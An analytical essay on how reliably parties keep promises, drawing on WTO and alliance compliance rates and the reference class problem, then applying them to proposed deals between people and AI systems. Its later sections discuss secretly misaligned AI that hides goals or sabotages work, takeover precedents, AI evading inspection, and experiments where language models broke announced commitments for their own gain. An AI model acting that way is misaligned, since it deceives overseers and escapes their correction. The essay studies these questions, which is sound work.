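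Canada, China and Brazil filed WTO complaints in 2025 about President Trump's new tariffs. The United States replied that the measures concerned national security, which it says WTO panels cannot review. Even if a panel ruled against it, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but in a case that American businesses had brought under American law. Trump then announced a temporary tariff under a different statute.

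### Whether the older rates still apply

The rates of 65 to 83 percent were measured under a system in which the loser could not stop a ruling. Now the most reluctant losers can keep their cases out of the count. Suppose ten members lose before a panel, and eight would comply. If the other two appeal into the void, only eight rulings take effect, and the measured compliance rate rises from 80 to 100 percent even though no member's behavior has improved. Reich's test also fails, because a winner cannot ask to retaliate while an appeal is pending.

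The older compliance rates are still a plausible guide to disputes within the interim arrangement, because members who join it give up the power to block a ruling. But those who join are presumably the members most willing to comply, so their rate may be higher, and two decided appeals are too few to tell.

The power to block rulings does not by itself ruin compliance. Davey judged that the WTO's success rate in its first decade was comparable to that of GATT, under which any losing country could have blocked a ruling but many chose not to. The United States has become more willing to use that power. It has blocked the rulings against its tariffs on China and on steel and aluminum, so its earlier compliance rate of 65 percent is probably too high for a similar ruling today.

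## Choosing a reference class for a compliance rate

A government using this record has to pick a rate from it. Suppose a small state has a bilateral defense treaty with the United States, which is many times stronger. They signed it fifteen years ago, and the American capability score has changed by 12 percent since. The small state wants to know how likely the United States is to fight if a neighbor attacks. It can look up how often states kept similar promises, but it first has to decide which promises are similar. The past cases it chooses are its reference class.

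### One promise, many classes

The American promise fits every class in this table, apart from the dates of some of them:

| Class of past cases | Source | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| All alliances tested by war, 1816–1944 | Leeds and colleagues | 74.5% |
| Decisions by individual states, 1816–1944 | *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | about 75% |
| All alliances, two centuries, newest count | Chiba and colleagues | about 67% |
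| States whose power had changed since signing, 1816–1944 | *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | 59% |
| All alliances, 1816–2003 | *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* | 50% |
| Two-member alliances after 1945 | Storm's list | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Defense pacts after 1945 | Storm | 14% (6 of 43) |
| American promises after 1945 | Storm | 0% (0 of 5) |

A small change in the example would add another possible rate. If the American score had moved by 8 percent instead of 12, the United States would count as a state whose power had not changed, and Leeds's model would predict that it keeps its promise 94 percent of the time.

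The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten Englishmen but helped nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should move there. Figures for English patients in Madeira would help, but the patient's age might matter too.

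Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, give an exact condition. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which lies inside the other, and

Pr(F given S₁) ≠ Pr(F given S₂)

where F is the outcome one wants to predict. Promises by the United States and promises by states whose power has changed are such a pair, since each class has members that the other lacks.

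Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule works when one class lies inside another, as defense pacts after 1945 lie inside defense pacts of all periods. It doesn't help when classes merely overlap, and it doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable.

Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem as a defect of the frequentist interpretation of probability, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every interpretation informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem. He suggested treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance that the protector fights given that it is the United States and the chance that it fights given that the treaty is a defense pact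 can then both be correct. But he conceded that this does not settle which one to act on. Calling the probability a degree of belief does not help either, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out, because one still has to decide which facts should shape the belief.

### The outside view and its critics

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people predicting how their own projects will go tend to reason from the details of the plan and end up too optimistic. They recommended starting from the results of similar projects, which forecasters now call taking the outside view. Kahneman illustrated this with a team he had joined to write a school textbook. Its members expected to need about two years, but they took eight. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had done, and the colleague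 recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

The small state can take an outside view by starting from one of the rates in the table and then adjusting it for what is unusual about its own treaty. This guards against reading too much into friendly speeches and joint exercises, since states whose allies deserted them often had those too.

One objection to the outside view is that it does not determine which reference class to use. Kahneman's colleague had an obvious set of similar teams in mind, but the small state has at least eight possible classes. A diplomat who wants to reassure the public can quote 74.5 percent, a general who wants a larger army can quote 14 percent, and both can claim to be taking the outside view. Forecasters call this exchange "reference class tennis".

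Another objection is that class rates discard too much information. Storm warns against generalizing from large datasets. She would use them as a foundation for studying alliances one by one, looking at the treaty's wording, the relationship between the allies and the circumstances of the conflict. She would also measure degrees of support instead of sorting promises into kept and broken. The United States had defense commitments to 71 states between 1945 and 2003, but all five tests of those commitments were in places where she thinks conflict was fairly likely from the start. A rate based on those five cases leaves out the American troops stationed in Europe, who numbered as many as 193,000.

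Case studies have their own weakness, because the scholar already knows how the crisis ended. It is easier to judge American help to Taiwan in 1958 sufficient after learning that Taiwan kept its islands. The small state has to judge beforehand, so it should adjust its estimate for a detail only as much as that kind of detail has predicted behavior in the past. Leeds measured how much a change in power matters, for instance, but a president's promise is harder to weigh. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden pledged to "defend every inch of NATO territory". Poland still raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked for American nuclear weapons on its soil, according to IGCC.

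### How precise the rates are

Each rate is also an estimate from a limited number of cases. The 74.5 percent figure is what 82 kept promises out of 110 would give. If the 110 cases were independent, so that the outcome of one revealed nothing about another, the standard error would be

√(0.745 × 0.255 / 110) = 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With a correction for the limited number of cases, it runs from roughly 66 to 82 percent. True rates outside this range would rarely produce a count like 82 out of 110.

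The same method gives 7 to 27 percent for defense pacts after 1945 and 10 to 43 percent for two-member alliances. Both ranges are well below 66 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these classes and the older rate. But the intervals account only for chance, not for mistaken verdicts or attackers' preference for victims with unreliable allies.

The standard error is useless for the American record, because with zero kept promises it comes out as zero. One can ask instead how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of five failures in a row:

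(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

A state that keeps 45 percent of its promises has a one-in-twenty chance of keeping none of five. The 45 percent figure is a one-sided bound because it limits the rate only from above. The record is hard to reconcile with a true rate of 74.5 percent, which would produce five failures out of five about once in 900 tries. But if Storm is right that American conduct in 1958 should count as support, changing that one verdict makes the record one out of five and raises the bound to 66 percent.

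These calculations assume independence, which decisions about the same war usually lack. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of cases in each group, and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. If the 110 cases came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would give as much information as 110 / 3, or about 37, independent cases. The interval would widen from 66–82 percent to 59–86 percent.

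The American record is even weaker evidence because some of its five cases are not independent. Two come from the Football War, in which the United States made a single decision to stay out. Two others are the Taiwan crises, which concerned the same islands and both happened under President Eisenhower. If each pair counts as one case, the record is zero out of three, and the true rate could be as high as 63 percent.

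### Several tests in a row

A state that relies on an ally for decades may need help more than once. If the ally has a 74.5 percent chance of keeping each promise, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 23 percent chance of keeping five in a row (0.745⁵) and a 5 percent chance of keeping ten (0.745¹⁰), so even a fairly dependable ally will probably fail at least once in a series of wars.

Few alliances face a series of tests. Storm's figures for 1945 to 2003 come to about one test for every four defense alliances in force. The Arab League, with seven entries, is an exception. Repetition matters more for promises that apply all the time, such as a promise not to attack. A partner with a 99 percent chance of keeping that promise in any given year has about a 60 percent chance of keeping it for 50 years.

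The independent calculation is too pessimistic if some allies are consistently more reliable than others. Suppose half of all allies keep each promise 94 percent of the time and the other half 59 percent, the two rates in Leeds's model. If every ally instead had the average rate of 76.5 percent, 26 percent would keep five promises in a row and 7 percent would keep ten. With the two groups, 40 percent keep five and 27 percent keep ten, because the more reliable allies continue to keep theirs. A good record therefore raises the probability that an ally will keep its next promise, from 76.5 percent for an ally chosen at random to about 91 percent for one that has already kept five.

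The calculation can also be too optimistic, because allies can become less reliable. An ally whose chance of keeping its promise starts at 94 percent and drops to 59 percent after its second test has only an 18 percent chance of passing all five. A broken promise may also encourage other attackers and so lead to more tests. And two wars at once can overstretch an ally that would have helped in either war alone.

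### From many classes to one figure

If the small state follows Reichenbach and narrows the class to promises like its own, made by a major power to a minor one in a two-member alliance after 1945, it will find seven on Storm's list. Two count as kept: the Soviet Union joined China's war against Japan in 1945, and Britain helped defend Malaysia against Indonesia from 1963 to 1966. Five count as broken: the Soviet Union's promises to Yugoslavia and Hungary, and the American promises to Pakistan and, twice, to Taiwan. The rate is 29 percent, but the interval runs from 8 to 64 percent, which covers four of the eight rates in the table.

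Narrowing the class further soon leaves too few cases to give a meaningful rate. Six yes-or-no features, such as whether the ally is a democracy or whether its power has changed, produce 64 combinations, so the 102 tests of defense pacts between 1816 and 2003 would average fewer than two per combination. An agreement without precedents, such as one between people and an AI system, has no cases at all in its narrowest class. Anyone who stops narrowing assumes that the ignored features make little difference.

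A regression such as Leeds's logit model uses all the cases and estimates the effect of each feature separately, so it can give a figure for a combination of features that never occurred. In her model, a state whose power had changed had a 41 percent chance of violation, or odds of 0.69. Suppose that figure describes a minor power, and that the odds are 1.7 times as high for major powers, as violation rates of 30 percent for them and 20 percent for minor powers would imply. The odds of an American violation would then be about 1.2, a 54 percent chance, and the small state could expect help 46 percent of the time. This assumes that a change in power raises the odds by the same factor for strong and weak states, and that the pattern up to 1944 still holds.

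Using a statistical model also assumes that it includes the features that matter. Nieman and Gibler found that the apparent reliability of democracies disappeared once they accounted for how dangerous the surrounding region was. A small democracy choosing between democratic and autocratic protectors would reach different conclusions depending on whether its model included regional danger. According to Roth and Tolbert, fitting a statistical model amounts to automatically grouping similar cases, so it does not solve the problem of choosing a reference class for a single case.

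The small state can also mix the classes. A common method adds imaginary cases from a broad class to the real ones from a narrow class:

estimate = (k + w × b) / (n + w)

The estimated compliance rate is (k + wb)/(n + w), where k is the number of promises kept out of n in the narrow class, b is the rate in the broad class, and w is the number of imaginary cases added at the broad rate. With the American record of zero out of five and a broad rate of two thirds, the estimate is 19 percent with two imaginary cases, 44 percent with ten, and 61 percent with fifty.

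The more states differ in reliability, the smaller w should be, so that the ally's own record counts for more. If all states were about equally reliable, five American cases would add little to what the broad class already shows, and w should be large. Scholars could estimate w from the data if many states had been through several tests each, but few have. The method also assumes that the broad class is the right one. If the small state uses the 14 percent rate for postwar defense pacts instead of two thirds, setting w at ten imaginary cases gives an estimate of 9 percent.

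The mix is probably the best of these methods for the small state, because it uses the American record without treating zero out of five as proof that the United States never helps. The state should still calculate it with more than one broad class and plan for the whole range, which is 9 to 44 percent here.

Disagreements between methods are easier to settle when there are many cases to predict. Roth and Tolbert use the example of a hospital that predicts which of its thousands of patients will have to return. If two models disagree about a large group of patients, the hospital can see how many come back. A sound model's average prediction for the group should be close to the share who return, so the hospital will find that at least one model is wrong and can correct it.

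The alliance record allows only a weak version of this test. If a model gave each of the seven promises on Storm's list a 75 percent chance of being kept, and the cases were independent, the probability that two or fewer were kept would be about 1 percent, which is good evidence against the model. At 50 percent the probability is 23 percent, so seven cases are too few to tell whether the true rate is nearer 50 percent or 25. Wars have added a new case about once every eight years.

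## Applying the record to agreements between humans and AI systems

No state or company has a history of treaties with AI systems, but several writers have proposed agreements with them as a safety measure. These writers are concerned about future "misaligned" systems, which would pursue goals their developers did not intend. A developer that discovered such a system would normally delete or retrain it, so the system might do better by hiding its goals or resisting. An agreement would give it something to gain from cooperating.

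How the treaty record applies depends on whether people or AI systems are stronger. Today people own AI systems and can switch them off, so people's promises are the most at risk of being broken. If AI systems became stronger than people, people would depend on AI systems to keep their promises.

### Proposals and existing promises

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a detailed legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and AI systems as two players who can each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each receives 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other nothing, and if both attack, each receives 1,000. Each player scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would score more if neither attacked than if both did.

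They argue that a pact not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it successfully, nobody would be left who could sue. They also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would work. Humans would lose something whenever they honored it, so an AI system would expect them to revoke it. The right also fails for some payoffs. An AI system that obeys its owners must get more than 1,000 points, or it would do better by attacking. The owners must get more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000 points, so the right would fail if attacking alone brought 3,999 points instead of 5,000.

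Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI system could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, so the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, which could let AI systems gain power quickly or unseen. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and of the computing power it needs to exist.

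In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggest deals that need no new rights. They consider AI systems that are secretly misaligned but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect a more capable successor to replace it. People could pay it to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging its work. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, and most of it would stay invested until people could establish whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

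An AI system would have good reason to distrust such an offer, because people control what it sees and remembers and often test it with invented situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden suggests that companies could avoid staging fake deals. They could also choose a phrase, block outsiders from using it, and always tell the truth in messages that contain it. And they could compensate AI systems that harmed their own interests by helping people. The forum version of the paper says this compensation would probably need a cap, because no company could match the value of an 80 percent chance of taking over the world. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on his work.

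Some AI developers have already made promises to their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. Earlier that year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic had offered to give money to causes chosen by an Anthropic model if it objected openly to its training, and they reported following through. These promises were easy to keep, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a promise became a burden.

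### Conquerors, traders and traitors

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small groups of Spanish and Portuguese invaders gained control of far larger societies with only a moderate technological advantage, partly by skillfully exploiting local politics. He inferred that an AI system might take over without being overwhelmingly superior. One objection is that smallpox devastated the Aztecs during the war, so the Spanish did not win through skill alone.

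Hernán Cortés also depended on Native allies, which makes the conquest of Mexico a case of promises between unequal partners. Tlaxcala supplied thousands of soldiers against the Aztec capital. Under Spanish rule it kept its own Native government but had to pay the Crown tribute in maize. It remained useful to Spain, and in 1591 several hundred Tlaxcalan families went north to help settle the frontier. Tlaxcala's relatively good treatment is consistent with the idea that strong parties treat useful partners well, though a single case cannot establish it.

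Salib and Goldstein rely on comparisons between states, suggesting that gains from trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to fight. But Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 while Soviet grain and oil were still arriving under a trade agreement, because German leaders expected to take more by force than they could buy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, rejects the comparison with trade. Defenders of the comparison rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argued that the principle does not show that the stronger party gains more from trade than from killing the weaker party and taking its resources. Horses,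 for example, could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that did not save them from slaughter.

Stastny and his coauthors compare an early AI system that helps a later one with someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will pay, though they call the analogy "potentially dubious". Such traitors have had mixed results. Stastny and his coauthors also note that a city's defenders might have too many potential traitors to buy off, while people might need to pay only one or a few AI systems.

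### Whether the stronger side still needs the weaker

A strong state has more reason to keep a promise while it still wants something from its partner. People would want an early AI system's help only until a better one replaced it, but most of the payment in Redwood Research's plan would come due long afterward. Ukraine was in a similar position after it gave up its warheads. The plan would avoid this problem for part of the deal by allowing immediate payment when an AI system can show right away that its behavior has improved.

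If AI systems were stronger than people, they would need a reason to keep trading with them. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems might have one even if they could do every job better. An AI system that hired people to maintain its computers could spend its own computing time on something more valuable. But Salib and Goldstein concede that this argument fails if the system is short of something people also need to live, such as energy.

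Their payoffs can show how much the choice between peace and attack depends on the value of human work. A side that attacks while the other does not gets 2,000 points more than it would from peace without trade. Suppose trade is worth another 300 points a year to the AI system, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before. All future trade is then worth 3,000 points, and peace is the better choice. If human work loses value and trade brings only 100 points a year, all future trade is worth 1,000 points, and attacking is better.

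Weak states often had something to offer that did not depend on their skills, such as a harbor or an airfield, and a protector could usually get it more easily by agreement than by conquest. People would also own land, power plants and computers. The alliance data cannot show whether an AI system would rather rent these than seize them, because that depends on what seizing them would damage.

### Who would be watching

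A government that deserts an ally may lose the trust of others. When people break a promise to an AI system, the most important trust they lose might be that of later AI systems, which learn about the past from their training text. Keeping early deals could make later offers more believable. But developers choose the training text and could leave out broken promises, so an AI system that knew this could discount even a good record.

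Trustees could also sue a company that withheld payment, if courts accepted the arrangement. But the legislature that granted AI systems contract rights could repeal them, and Congress's treatment of Native American treaties shows how little such rights may be worth when the promisee cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would lose by repealing rights they profit from. That is plausible for rights to trade, but less so for an old debt to a retired model.

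Only other AI systems could do much to punish a dominant one, and there might not be any. Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level system could plausibly be the only important one, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as a single agent. The closest parallel in the record is the permanent members of the Security Council, which often disobeyed rulings when few governments could pressure them, though each still had to deal with other great powers.

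### Repeated dealings

The case for contracts between humans and AI systems depends on repeated trade, because a party that cheats in one small trade loses the later ones. Morrow's evidence on the laws of war gives this some support, since enemies who could respond to each other in kind tended to behave alike.

Repetition encourages cooperation less when both sides know which deal will be the last. If cheating pays in the last deal, neither side can expect cooperation then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the deal before it, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein use this logic to explain why an AI system would distrust a right that it expected people to revoke. An early AI system that expects to be replaced may have the same problem with trade.

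Many deals between humans and AI systems would not be repeated. For simplicity, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* does not assume repeated deals with the same system, though it says many of the barriers would probably apply to those too. By default, a model also forgets a negotiation when it ends, while the people it negotiated with remember it. They could learn from a failed negotiation what the model wants and use that against it in the next one. States that negotiate repeatedly all keep records, so the treaty data has no close equivalent to this imbalance.

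### How far power would shift

An AI system has no population, army or steel output of its own, so nobody can calculate a capability score for it. But by any sensible measure, a change from property to dominant power would far exceed the 10 percent threshold that separates a 6 percent risk of violation from a 41 percent risk in Leeds's figures. Her figures do not show how much the risk grows beyond that threshold.

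Salib and Goldstein's example of bargaining gives a better idea of what would happen. In it, humans and AI systems compete for all the world's resources, a war would destroy 20 percent of them, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from war and humans could expect 4 percent. An equal split would no longer hold, but a division that left humans with between 4 and 24 percent could.

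The room for agreement is always the 20 percent that war would destroy. An AI system that could win without damaging anything would leave no room for agreement. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails against such a system, though they think a system would have to be extremely capable to win that way.

The expected shift in power also threatens promises that people make now. If people think AI systems will soon be stronger, they have a reason to revoke the systems' rights while they still can, just as a declining state may prefer to fight a war early. People have less reason to break a promise to pay a retired model, because its weights no longer change and paying it need not strengthen a rival. The promise also gives the model an interest in people keeping control, since nobody else has promised to pay it.

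### Whom the promise binds

States outlast their governments, and most new governments accept the treaties they inherit. A company's promise is less secure because the company can go bankrupt, be sold or come under government control. Paying the promised money into a separate foundation at the start protects the AI system from some of these changes.

The AI party to an agreement is harder to identify than a state. A single model can run as thousands of copies at once, and an agreement with one copy is of little use unless the others follow it. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal or putting a summary of it in the model's later instructions, but is unsure how well this would work.

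The developer also controls further training, which could change the model's goals. It could, in effect, replace the party it had made a promise to with one that wanted nothing. The Soviet Union did something similar to Hungary in 1956, when it installed a government and then relied on that government's consent. Preserving the original weights would at least let someone find out later what the original model had wanted.

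If AI systems were stronger, people would have to judge whether an AI system was still the same party that had made the agreement. An AI system that had kept its word for years might change its goals or build a successor with different ones. Leeds found that states broke alliances more often after a change in how they made policy, and an AI system might go through many such changes in the time a state goes through one.

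### Whether anyone could see a breach

Most broken alliance promises are hard to hide, because everyone can see whether an army arrives. Agreements with an AI model can be harder to check. A model that is no longer running cannot check whether anyone has made the promised payment to the foundation. People may also be unable to tell whether the model is keeping its side, since it could hold back its best ideas or write slightly insecure software without leaving clear evidence.

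Stastny and his coauthors propose waiting to judge whether an AI system has kept an agreement. If a company stored the model and records of its work, investigators with better tools could later determine whether the model had secretly sabotaged anything. No government has been able to examine an ally's thinking in this way, so agreements with AI systems could turn out easier to verify than treaties in this respect. But the method relies on tools that do not yet exist, and it assumes that people will still be in control when those tools arrive.

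A stronger AI system would be harder to inspect. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to disclose how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. Systems that refused would lose money or trading rights. Salib and Goldstein cite New START as an example of trust built through repeated inspection. Russia later suspended its participation, and a dominant AI system could likewise stop cooperating with inspectors once the penalties no longer mattered to it.

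### Experiments with current models

Researchers can test directly whether AI models do what they announce. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the rules of six games, told each model which action it had publicly announced, and then had it choose privately. Across all games and group sizes, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Most of these deviations served the model's own interest, and in most cases the model's written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

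The researchers had assigned those announcements, so a model that broke one was breaking a commitment it had not chosen. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models choose their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, after which all five saw the results. The study produced about 126,000 observations from three models. The table gives examples from groups in which all five players were the same model.

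| Model | Game with a low rate of broken announcements | Game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so false announcements hurt the whole group. In Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. In the games with the highest rates, the private plans showed that the models had usually intended from the start to break their announcements.

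A high rate of broken announcements did not always mean that a model exploited the others. In Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements by saying it would order an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 points per player, compared with 2.00 for groups of GPT-5.2, whose members ordered expensive meals. Like a simple count of treaty violations, the rate does not measure how much harm each breach does.

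Experience changed some models' behavior. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of Diner's Dilemma but only 6 percent in the second, and 12 to 28 percent after that. In Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everyone loses, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth round. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

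*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports much better promise-keeping in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's model. Some people played against an AI and others against another person, and the players could send messages. They kept 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate but carried out only 50 percent of their threats to punish. In games against the AI, 63 to 68 percent of messages contained a promise, compared with 45 percent in games between people. These promises are closer to the proposed trades than the one-sided announcements are, because they concern an exchange that both sides want to continue.

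Experiments like these are a better starting point than the conduct of states for predicting whether a particular model will keep a small agreement. They test the model itself, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times and vary one condition at a time. But the results range from 0 to 98.6 percent, which raises the reference-class problem again, and a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. The models in the games of Shi and colleagues also faced no penalty for breaking their announcements, whereas a government that breaks a treaty can lose allies or trade.

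The experiments are a much weaker guide to how a dominant AI system would behave, because it could gain far more from a breach than any player in these games. The games of Shi and colleagues also offer no evidence about how people would treat promises to an AI system. The conduct of strong states toward partners that could not retaliate is more relevant to that question, as is the developers' own short record. Stastny and his coauthors propose a more direct test. Researchers would offer deals to models trained to hide their abilities, see whether the models then perform better, and deliver what they had promised.
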